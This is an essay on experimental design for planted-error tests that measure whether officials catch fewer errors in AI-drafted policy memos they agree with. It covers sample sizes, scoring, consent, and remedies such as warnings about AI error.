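Mahoney could reverse a manuscript's findings by swapping the labels on a graph, but a policy memo needs evidence on both sides, such as revenue for the charge and lost sales against it, so that either recommendation is defensible. People with no opinion on the charge can read both versions beforehand and rate how well the recommendation follows from the evidence. The memo should open with its recommendation, because agreement can't affect how people check a passage if they don't yet know what the memo concludes. Mahoney's typing mistake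 was in the methods section, so reviewers who read straight through reached it before they saw the results.

Evaluators should only have to say what is wrong, because having to type in the correct value discouraged people from flagging errors in the greenhouse gas experiment.

For the last step, Ebadian and colleagues' strict scoring rule would suit the memos. They counted a flaw as found only if a model identified the altered detail and explained what was wrong with it and why that mattered. Under this rule, an evaluator who marks the sentence about shop sales but writes "this survey is too small" doesn't score a hit, because the reason is wrong. Scorers can still differ in how generous they are. In the same study, a second AI judge accepted 23 of 80 answers that the first had not accepted as full matches. Two people should therefore score every report independently. They should also guess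 which side each evaluator was on, to test whether the wording revealed it.

### One item in full

Suppose both memos on the congestion charge describe a survey from a city that already has one. The survey covered 400 shops in three districts, and 60 of them, or 15%, reported lower sales after the charge began. The researcher prepares four copies of the paragraph describing the survey.

| Copy | Shops in each district | Share reporting lower sales | Whom the error helps |
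|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 180, 120 and 100 | 15% | No error |
| Low percentage | 180, 120 and 100 | 5% | Supporters of the charge |
| High percentage | 180, 120 and 100 | 25% | Opponents of the charge |
| Wrong subtotal | 180, 120 and 120 | 15% | Neither |

Each copy goes into a memo that recommends the charge and a memo that recommends against it, which makes eight versions.

If the 5% appears only in the memo for the charge and the 25% only in the memo against it, the test can't separate the effect of agreeing with a memo from the effect of liking its wrong number. A supporter of the charge would like both the recommendation and the wrong number in the first memo and dislike both in the second. This design would be simpler, and its mistakes are the ones you would expect from a biased adviser. The table gives invented hit rates for supporters, in which agreeing with the memo lowers the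 rate by 10 percentage points and liking the wrong number lowers it by 20.

| Supporters' hit rates | Memo says 5% | Memo says 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Memo for the charge | 35% | 55% |
| Memo against the charge | 45% | 65% |

With the simple design, the researcher compares detection rates of 35% and 65% and reports a gap of 30 points, three times the true effect of agreeing with the advice. If she swaps which number goes in which memo, she compares 55% with 45% and concludes that supporters are better at catching errors in advice they agree with. To get the correct answer of 10 points, she has to use both numbers in both memos and average the results.

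The €60 million error in the officials' memo has the same problem. A supporter may miss it simply because they are happy with a large number.

Even if both numbers appear in both memos, the results can't distinguish between two explanations. People may notice a figure of 5% in a memo that opposes the charge because it looks out of place there, or the effect of agreeing with the memo may depend on whether the wrong number is also welcome. The wrong subtotal avoids this problem because it has no bearing on whether the charge is a good idea. If supporters still miss it more often in the memo for the charge, and opponents miss it more often in the memo against, the most likely reason is that they agree with the advice.

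### Checking that the errors are fair

Evaluators should be able to detect every planted error from the memo alone. Ebadian and colleagues set the same requirement for the flaws in their experiment plans, and had people with graduate training in machine learning check a sample. Each checker first saw the sound and flawed plans in random order, with the differences highlighted, and chose the sounder one or said the choice was unclear. After answering, the checker learned which flaw the researchers had intended and judged it valid, ambiguous or invalid.

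The checkers accepted 166 of 210 pairs. Ebadian and colleagues had deliberately included many pairs that strong models got wrong. After adjusting for this, they estimated that 86% of the full set was valid (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%). When checkers rejected a pair, they usually agreed that the edit had changed the plan but saw the change as a reasonable alternative or a trade-off.

They accepted 93% of the pairs that at least two of three strong models had solved, but only 66% of the pairs that none had. So if hardly anyone finds a planted error in a pilot, the researcher should consider that it may not be an error. This risk is greater for logical errors than for arithmetic ones, because nobody can defend 5% as a reasonable alternative to 15%.

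Ebadian and colleagues used one checker per pair. For the memos, two would be better, one from each side of the debate, with the recommendation hidden from both. If only the opponent of the charge considers something an error, it isn't suitable for the test.

A valid error can still be harder to spot in one copy than in another. Both 5% and 25% are 10 points from the correct value, but 5% is a third of it and 25% is less than twice it, so 5% may look odder to someone doing the sum roughly. Replacing 5% with 9% would make the two errors equal in proportion. The researcher can also compare the hit rates of people with no opinion on the charge, but an affordable pilot will detect only large differences. With 95 readers per copy and hit rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points. Using each number in both memos protects better against unequal difficulty, because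 an easy error then raises the hit rate on both congenial and uncongenial advice.

Every version should also contain the same number of clues to the planted error. In Mahoney's study, reviewers who saw no results had only one clue, the impossible division of eight children. The other reviewers also saw a table showing twelve children, so the 36% hit rate of those who saw no results is not strictly comparable with the others' rates. In the memo, the share of shops with lower sales should appear only once.

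### Unplanned errors and unfinished searches

The memos will probably contain some errors that nobody planted. When a report doesn't match the planted error, the scorers have to decide whether it identifies a real mistake. If it does, it should not count as a false alarm, and the researcher can analyse it separately. An unplanned error in the shared text appears in every version, so it can serve as an extra test, as Mahoney's accidental typing mistake did. The researcher should publish a dated list of the planted errors after the test, because later readers can easily lose track of which errors were deliberate. Boudreau's review of peer-review experiments, for example, describes Mahoney's typing mistake as deliberate, and also gives the hit rate for supportive results as about 31% instead of 25%.

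Evaluators may also stop looking once they have found some errors. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, recalls in letters to *Times Higher Education* (Greenhalgh and Wells) that she unknowingly reviewed a paper in which the *BMJ* had planted eight errors. She listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, but they never asked. She suspects that many other reviewers did the same. If so, they could have found more errors than they reported.

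Radiologists have studied a similar problem for over 50 years. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, review evidence that people who find one abnormality in an image are more likely to miss another. Researchers disagree about how much of this happens because people stop searching too early, and tests of that explanation have had mixed results. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, report evidence for it from a task where people looked for faint faces hidden in pictures of natural scenes.

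The effect is also easy to miscalculate. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, show that the usual calculation can show an effect when none exists. After they corrected it, the modest effects in two of their data sets were no longer significant. Planting one error per memo avoids most of this problem. Evaluators could still stop searching early after finding an unplanned error, so the experimenter should ask them in the instructions to read to the end, and on the form whether they noticed anything else.

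Evaluators may carry suspicion from one memo to the next. Kovach and colleagues studied cases where an AI contradicted people who were nearly certain of their answer and who then barely changed it, which suggests that they thought the AI had made an obvious mistake. People moved less towards its advice on the next photograph, but the drop was under 1 percentage point once the researchers allowed for differences between people and rounds. Trust may carry over more strongly. Jones and colleagues found that a helpful track record made an AI assistant, but not human advisers, more persuasive later. The researcher should therefore randomise the order of the memos, give no feedback until the end, and check whether the gap already appears in the first memo each person reads.

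### How many memos should contain an error

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for targets. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare, which indicates a higher criterion for reporting a target, and they look at fewer objects in each image.

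If evaluators respond to memos in the same way, the planting rate will affect the size of the gap. Suppose the two groups have hit rates of 60% and 40% when half of the memos contain an error. If errors become rare and both groups grow more reluctant to object by the same amount (0.75 on the scale used for c, measured relative to sound passages), their hit rates fall to about 31% and 16%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 15.

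Rare errors take many readings to study. To collect 95 judgments of flawed memos, a researcher needs 190 readings if half of the memos are flawed and 950 if a tenth are. A researcher could reasonably start with half and repeat the test at a lower rate if a gap in detection appears. The planting rate must be the same for memos on both sides.

All evaluators should also receive the same instructions about how many errors to expect. *Great expectations* reports that small differences in initial instructions can greatly affect how people search when they get no feedback.

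### Analysing the reports

For each flawed memo that someone reads, the researcher records a hit or a miss. A mixed logistic regression can then estimate how agreement affects the chance of a hit, while allowing for the fact that some people are more careful and some errors are easier:

log-odds of a hit = β₀ + β₁(P × A) + β₂(P × E) + β₃(A × E) + β₄P + β₅A + β₆E + u + w

P is 1 if the evaluator supports the policy and −1 if they oppose it. A is 1 if the memo recommends the policy and −1 if it recommends against it. E is 1 if the error favours the policy, −1 if it counts against it and 0 if it does neither.

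The congeniality term is P × A, which equals 1 when the evaluator agrees with the memo and −1 when they don't. A negative β₁ means that people miss more errors in advice they agree with. For a person of average skill and an error of average difficulty, a β₁ of about −0.41 means that the chance of detection falls from 60% when they disagree with the memo to 40% when they agree. The next two terms cover the complications in the shop survey. P × E records whether the evaluator would welcome the wrong number, and A × E records whether that number fits the memo's conclusion.

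The last two terms are random effects. The model gives each evaluator a value u for general skill and each item a value w for how easy its error is to detect, and assumes both follow bell curves. Without u, the analysis would treat ten misses by one careless evaluator as ten independent pieces of evidence. Without w, a result that depends on a few unusual errors could look like a general finding. With enough data, the researcher should also let the effect of agreement vary between evaluators and between items.

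P can take any value from 1, for complete confidence that the policy will succeed, to −1, for complete confidence that it will fail. The official who gives the charge an 80% chance of success scores 0.6, and the one who gives it 25% scores −0.5. Adding a second variable for how much each person wants the policy, also multiplied by A, can help separate the effect of wanting the policy from the effect of believing it will work. The model can also include trust in AI.

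This regression covers only hits, so the researcher also needs false alarm rates to calculate sensitivity and the criterion for each kind of advice. These can come from the clean copies, where the same sentence about shops has the correct 15%. But few people will object to a correct sum. If 2 of 95 readers do, one more or one fewer would change d′ by 0.2 to 0.3, so it is better to pool all the sound passages that evaluators could have marked, and to use the same set of passages with each kind of advice.

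### How many judgments the test needs

If p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates, the number of independent judgments needed for each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For hit rates of 60% and 40%, n is 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, so the researcher needs about 95 judgments of errors in congenial advice and the same number in uncongenial advice.

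Detecting the difference between the antibiotic trial's hit rates of 17% and 8.2% takes about 220 judgments per version. Detecting a difference between 50% and 40% takes about 385 per version.

These numbers apply only if every judgment comes from a different person. Several judgments from one person give less information than the same number from different people, because someone who misses one error is likely to miss others. If each person contributes m judgments to a group and judgments from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the researcher has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four judgments each and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6, so 95 becomes 152 judgments from 38 people, and 220 becomes 352 from 88 people.

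That calculation applies when one group reads only congenial advice and another reads only uncongenial advice. In the protocol above, each person reads both, so differences in general skill largely cancel out and the researcher may need fewer judgments. That advantage disappears if agreement affects some people much more than others. Differences between errors also matter, and adding people can't make up for having only two or three items. The safest way to choose a sample size is to simulate the whole experiment with plausible values for these differences.

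### Deception and consent

Planted-error tests usually hide something from the people who take them. Boudreau describes how one medical journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, handled this. Baxt and colleagues sent 262 of its reviewers an invented migraine trial with 23 errors. Two months earlier, the journal had written to all its reviewers to say that it would soon assess their performance and that they could opt out. It did not tell them how or when it would assess them. The researchers also had approval from an ethics board.

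At the *BMJ*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn planted eight errors in a real paper, with its authors' consent. They told four groups of reviewers that they were in a study of ways to improve peer review, and told a fifth group nothing. Reviewers in all five groups found about two of the errors on average. Telling reviewers about the study therefore had no obvious effect on how many errors they found, although the groups were small and none of the reviewers knew that the errors were deliberate.

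People may resent the deception afterwards. Of the 57 reviewers who answered Mahoney's follow-up questionnaire, only 4 had been somewhat suspicious, but 13 reacted negatively, mostly because he had deceived them. Reviewers had also done a lot of unpaid work for him. One review was almost 2,000 words long, and another reviewer had calculated a statistical test by hand on the invented data. Researchers should at least pay evaluators of AI memos for their time.

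Lying about the AI is harder to justify than hiding an error, and it can spoil the result. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, discusses an experiment in which Rastogi and colleagues asked people to predict whether students would pass a class. They told participants that an AI model was 85% accurate, then reversed some of its predictions, which reduced its accuracy on the test to 58%. They interpreted people's reliance on the wrong predictions as bias. Collins objects that it is reasonable to follow advice after hearing that it is 85% accurate, and that deception erodes trust in experimenters, which also affects the results. That would be a particular problem for a researcher who needs people to believe an announcement that both sides' memos have the same error rate.

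Researchers can avoid most of this by telling evaluators that an AI system drafted the memos, that the researchers edited them and that some contain deliberate errors. This is all true, and it withholds only where the errors are and that the test concerns agreement. The disclosure will make evaluators more suspicious than they would be at work, so the hit rates will probably be too high. That is acceptable for the sake of informed consent, especially since the suspicion applies to both kinds of advice.

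### Keeping planted errors out of real decisions

An official who reads that 25% of shops lost sales may repeat the figure to a colleague or vote based on it. Using an invented city removes most of this danger, and the researcher can correct every error before people leave. But it is also less realistic, since people may care little about a charge they will never pay.

If the test uses a real policy, evaluators should read copies that can't reach anyone who is making the decision. Someone outside the research team should hold a list of the planted errors and have the authority to stop the test if the decision is moved earlier. Evaluators should get the corrected memo at the end of the session, with each change marked, because a warning that "some figures were wrong" would leave them unsure which ones to forget. Researchers shouldn't plant errors about safety, such as a wrong drug dose, in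 live advice. They should also withhold individual scores from employers, because someone could otherwise lose a promotion for missing a planted error.

Flawed memos can also cause problems after the test. Someone may find one online without its corrections, or a developer may use it to train a language model that later takes the test. Ebadian and colleagues published only some of their flawed plans and offer the rest to researchers on request. Their files contain a distinctive string of text that helps developers detect whether a model was trained on the plans. A researcher who shares her memos could do the same, and put the correct figures in the same file as the wrong ones.

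## Testing whether a correction removes the gap

Suppose that, in a test, officials catch 60% of the errors in AI advice they disagree with and 40% of the errors in advice they agree with. The council might try to fix this by, for example, adding a warning about AI mistakes to every memo. To test the remedy, a researcher can randomly assign half of the officials to receive it and give everyone the same planted-error test. The officials without the remedy provide the baseline. If she instead tested the same people before and after the remedy, she couldn't separate its effect from the effect of practice.

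The residual gap is the detection gap that remains after the correction. The residual share expresses it as a fraction of the original gap:

residual share = gap after correction / gap before correction

A share of 0% means the gap is gone, and 100% means the remedy did not change it. But two remedies with the same share can have very different effects on how many errors people catch.

| | Hit rate, uncongenial | Hit rate, congenial | Gap | Residual share | Overall hit rate |
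|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 60% | 40% | 20 points | | 50% |
| Remedy A | 65% | 60% | 5 points | 25% | 62.5% |
| Remedy B | 45% | 40% | 5 points | 25% | 42.5% |

The overall rates assume equal numbers of errors in each kind of advice. Remedy A helps people find errors in advice they agree with. Remedy B doesn't, and it makes people worse at finding errors in advice they disagree with, as might happen if the council told its staff to be less hostile to memos they disliked. A remedy can also widen the gap and still be useful. If it raised the two hit rates to 80% and 55%, the residual share would be 125%, but people would catch more errors in both kinds of advice. Training for journal reviewers might have this effect.

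The researcher should therefore report all four hit rates, along with the false alarm rates. Suppose remedy A also raises the false alarm rate from 10% to 25% for both kinds of advice. Sensitivity (d′) then falls from 1.53 to 1.06 for uncongenial advice and from 1.03 to 0.93 for congenial advice. People would be catching more errors only because they were objecting to more advice, whether or not it contained an error.

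### Considering the opposite

The best-known remedy comes from the same line of research as the death-penalty studies. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that people are biased partly because they fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. If so, helping people think of those possibilities should work better than asking them to be fair.

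Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with 150 people in total, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They told some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They led others to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by using materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than being told to be fair did.

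*How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017) describes how two groups were given different instructions for judging the death-penalty evidence. One group had to weigh it like a fair judge or juror. The other had to ask, at each step, whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. According to Stafford, the first group was as biased as people in the original study, while the second no longer preferred studies that agreed with them.

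That would be a residual share of about zero, but the groups were probably too small to show that no bias remained. The two experiments had 150 people in total and at least three conditions each, so the groups would have averaged 25 people or fewer.

Later results are mixed. A preregistered experiment compared considering the opposite with two other remedies, and none of the three significantly reduced biased assimilation. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* tested the technique against anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting value, in ratings of suppliers. Among people who started from a high value, considering the opposite lowered the cost rating from 6.21 to 5.75, a drop that was significant only by a one-sided test. It did not significantly change the service rating.

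None of these experiments counted planted errors, and a change in ratings does not necessarily mean that people noticed more errors. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two ways the technique could work without anyone finding a fault. People may settle on a point between their first judgement and the opposite one, or become less certain and choose an answer near the middle of the scale. A supporter of the congestion charge could lower her rating of the memo from 8 to 6 for either reason and still believe that the charge will raise €60 million.

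If the technique helps with planted errors, it probably does so at the inspection step. A supporter of the charge who asks whether she would accept the same revenue figure in a memo against it may decide to check the sum. But she has to ask this about the figure that contains the error, and the instruction doesn't identify it. The technique also can't help her recognise an error she lacks the knowledge to see.

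An experimenter can also provide the opposing case instead of asking people to imagine it, as Recchia and colleagues did by presenting arguments for both answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream views on COVID-19 switched from a correct verdict to an incorrect one 8.6% of the time after a debate between AIs, compared with 22.9% after hearing from a single AI adviser.

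### Hiding the conclusion

People can't go easy on a conclusion they haven't seen. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) describes a plan to use this idea in peer review at *BMC Psychology*. Reviewers and editors would first see only a paper's background and methods, and decide from those whether to accept it provisionally. They would then see the results and discussion, mainly to check that the researchers had done what they said they would.

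In a registered report, a stricter version of results-free review, reviewers judge the plan before anyone collects data. Button and colleagues point out that this can delay a study by months, whereas researchers can submit a finished study for results-free review. They planned a small pilot and then a randomised trial to measure the effects on publication bias and editors' decisions, but did not propose to plant errors.

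Hiding the conclusion should make people inspect advice equally closely whether or not they agree with it, and make them equally willing to report the errors they find. If supporters and opponents of a result read identical methods and neither group can guess the outcome, agreement can't affect how many errors they catch in those methods. The residual share for those errors should be zero by design, so it is more useful to measure how hiding the conclusion changes the hit rate.

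Among reviewers who saw no results, 36% noticed Mahoney's accidental typing mistake, compared with an average of 48% across the groups that saw clearly welcome or unwelcome results. If these figures are taken at face value, hiding the results would have removed the gap but lowered overall detection by 12 points, much like remedy B. But the groups were tiny, and the reviewers without results had one fewer clue, so this is only a reason to measure the hit rate.

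For the memo, the council could show officials the traffic forecast and the revenue calculation first, have them mark any errors, and only then reveal the recommendation. Officials should be able to add objections later but not delete any, much as the AI judges in Tapwal and colleagues' remedy could not change their notes. This should work well for the €60 million figure. It can't work for the claim that a charge will cut traffic by a fifth, because that almost gives away the conclusion. Officials may also guess the recommendation from the evidence, so the researcher should ask them for a guess before revealing it. She should also count the errors in the recommendation itself, which officials will still read knowing which side it supports.

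### Warnings about AI error

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports the experiments that come closest to a planted-error test of a remedy. Participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue, and only had to judge whether dark or light cells were more common. A recommendation, "positive" or "negative", appeared above each picture, and participants believed it came from an AI system.

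Participants judged 60 pictures with the AI and then 25 without it. The AI was wrong on 10 of the 60, all of the same kind, in which the correct colour led by only 60% to 40%. In the table, a hit means classifying one of these 10 correctly despite the AI's advice. The last column gives the share of pictures of this kind that people classified correctly later, without the AI.

| Experiment | What people read about the AI | Hit rate with the AI | Correct after the AI was off |
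|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 87% | 93% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 80% | 87% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 71% | 81% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 83% | 87% |
| 2 | No warning | 71% | 73% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 68% | 85% |
| 3 | No warning | 65% | 76% |

In the first experiment, people who read that 20% of the advice was wrong did better than people who read nothing about accuracy, though the difference was significant only in the second half of the AI phase. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate, but the difference between the group told the error rate and the group told the accuracy rate could easily be due to chance.

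The general warning improved the hit rate by about 12 points in the second experiment and 3 points in the third. The 95% confidence interval for the third experiment's improvement, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, runs from about −9 to 15 points. That range includes the second experiment's improvement, so the third experiment doesn't show that the warning failed.

In the third experiment, a group who never saw any AI advice classified 96% of the equivalent pictures correctly. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by 31 points in the unwarned group and 28 points in the warned group, a residual share of 90%. After the AI was turned off, the unwarned group was 18 points behind people who had never used it and the warned group was 9 points behind, a residual share of 50%.

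People rejected correct advice about equally often with and without a warning. When the AI was right about equally mixed pictures, people in every group that had the AI erred 3% to 7% of the time. But this task was easy enough that people could ignore the AI and still do well. In a harder task, a warning might lead them to reject good advice. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

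A warning could make people look at the picture more carefully, or it could make them more willing to overrule the AI when the two conflict, and these results don't show which. When Brown and colleagues warned an AI judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable, the warning probably mainly changed what the judge reported, because the judge had often reached the right answer already.

We also can't tell from the experiments whether a warning would narrow a detection gap, because Vicente and Matute invented the disease so that nobody would have prior beliefs about it. A warning that AI makes mistakes applies equally to both officials, but the opponent of the charge may use it more, because it gives him a reason to distrust a memo he already dislikes. If the warning raised his hit rate from 60% to 75% and the supporter's from 40% to 45%, it would improve detection for both but widen the gap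 from 20 points to 30.

### When "no significant difference" means little

In the third experiment, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly when Vicente and Matute compared them directly. The researchers still conclude that the warning reduced people's tendency to repeat the AI's mistakes once the AI was off, because the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI and the warned group did not. But those two results don't show that the warned and unwarned groups differ from each other.

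The 9-point difference between the warned group and people who had never used the AI wasn't clearly zero either. Its p-value was 0.485 after a correction for the many comparisons, but would have been about 0.04 without it. The warning may well have helped, but the data don't show that it removed the problem.

Button and colleagues explain that although a significant result lets a researcher reject the idea that there is no effect, a non-significant one doesn't let her claim that there is none. They add that studies with only a 20% chance of detecting a real effect are common.

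Suppose a remedy halves the gap, leaving hit rates of 55% and 45%, and the researcher collects 95 judgments of each kind of advice. That sample size gave her an 80% chance of detecting the original 20-point gap, but only about a 28% chance of detecting the remaining 10-point gap. In nearly three out of four such experiments, she would find no significant gap and might conclude that the remedy had removed it.

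She could instead test whether the gap has changed. The experiment then has four cells: congenial and uncongenial advice, each with and without the remedy. The number of independent judgments needed in each cell is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [sum of p(1 − p) over the four cells] / (change in the gap)²

If hit rates are 60% and 40% without the remedy and 55% and 45% with it, n is 7.84 × 0.975 / 0.01, or about 760 judgments per cell. That is eight times the 95 needed to detect the original gap. The change in the gap is half as large as the original gap, which multiplies the number by four, and it depends on four uncertain hit rates instead of two, which doubles it again. With twice as many cells, the total rises from 190 judgments to about 3,060. If the remedy removed the whole gap, detecting the change would take about 190 judgments per cell.

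The residual share is also very uncertain in a small study. With 95 judgments per cell, a residual share of 25% for remedy A would be compatible with both complete removal of the gap and no improvement.

### Showing that the remaining gap is small

An equivalence test can show that the remaining gap is too small to matter, though no experiment can show that it is exactly zero. Before collecting any data, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest gap she would be willing to ignore. She then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the remaining gap and calls the gap negligible only if the whole interval is within that margin of zero. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. A small, noisy study can't pass just because it is small, since its interval will be too wide.

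Suppose the margin is 10 points and remedy A leaves a 5-point gap. With 95 judgments per cell, the interval runs from about −7 to 17 points, so the researcher can't rule out a gap that matters. An ordinary significance test on the same data would find no significant gap. With 760 judgments per cell, the interval runs from about 1 to 9 points, so she can say that a gap probably remains and that it is smaller than 10 points.

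The margin should depend on how much harm a missed error does. A 5-point gap means that out of every 100 errors, supporters miss five more than opponents do, which may be tolerable for dates but not for drug doses. Stricter margins require many more judgments. If a remedy removes the gap and both hit rates are 50%, giving it an 80% chance of passing the test takes about 430 judgments per cell for a margin of 10 points and about 1,710 for a margin of 5. Repeated judgments from the same person raise these numbers, as they did for the original test.

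Remedies A and B both leave a gap of 5 points, so both could pass an equivalence test. The researcher still needs the individual hit rates and the false alarm rates to see how each remedy narrowed the gap.

### Testing again later

A correction that works in the session where people first use it may not last. Someone who has just read an instruction to consider the opposite can also guess what result the experimenter wants. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people read the warning at the start of a task that took about 14 minutes online, and nobody tested them again on another day.

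*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* shows how to test a correction some time after it is given. In the study, 290 graduate students played a computer game designed to reduce confirmation bias. They also solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the Space Shuttle Challenger, without knowing that it was connected to the game. Some played before the case and others afterwards, depending on the training schedule. Those who had already played were 19% less likely to choose the worse solution, which confirmed the initial hypothesis. The case came 18 days after the training on average, according to PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making the promising path to overcoming cognitive bias*.

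The researchers didn't assign the order at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. They also measured which solution students chose, not whether they found a mistake in the case. But students who had forgotten about bias, or never connected it with their coursework, had no reminder.

The council could do something similar with its officials. In January, they could agree that researchers may check their work at some point during the year. They would then receive the remedy in February and the test memos, not labeled as a test, in May. The memos should cover new policies and contain new kinds of error, since officials who learned in February to recalculate revenue totals may still overlook a bad survey. The comparison group should also take the test in May, because its hit rates may have changed since the winter.

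If remedy A leaves a gap of 5 points in February and 18 in May, it works only as a reminder, and the council would have to repeat it with every memo. Printing a warning at the top of each page would take little effort, but officials may stop reading it after the first few weeks. The researcher would have to check this by testing people who had been seeing the warning for months.
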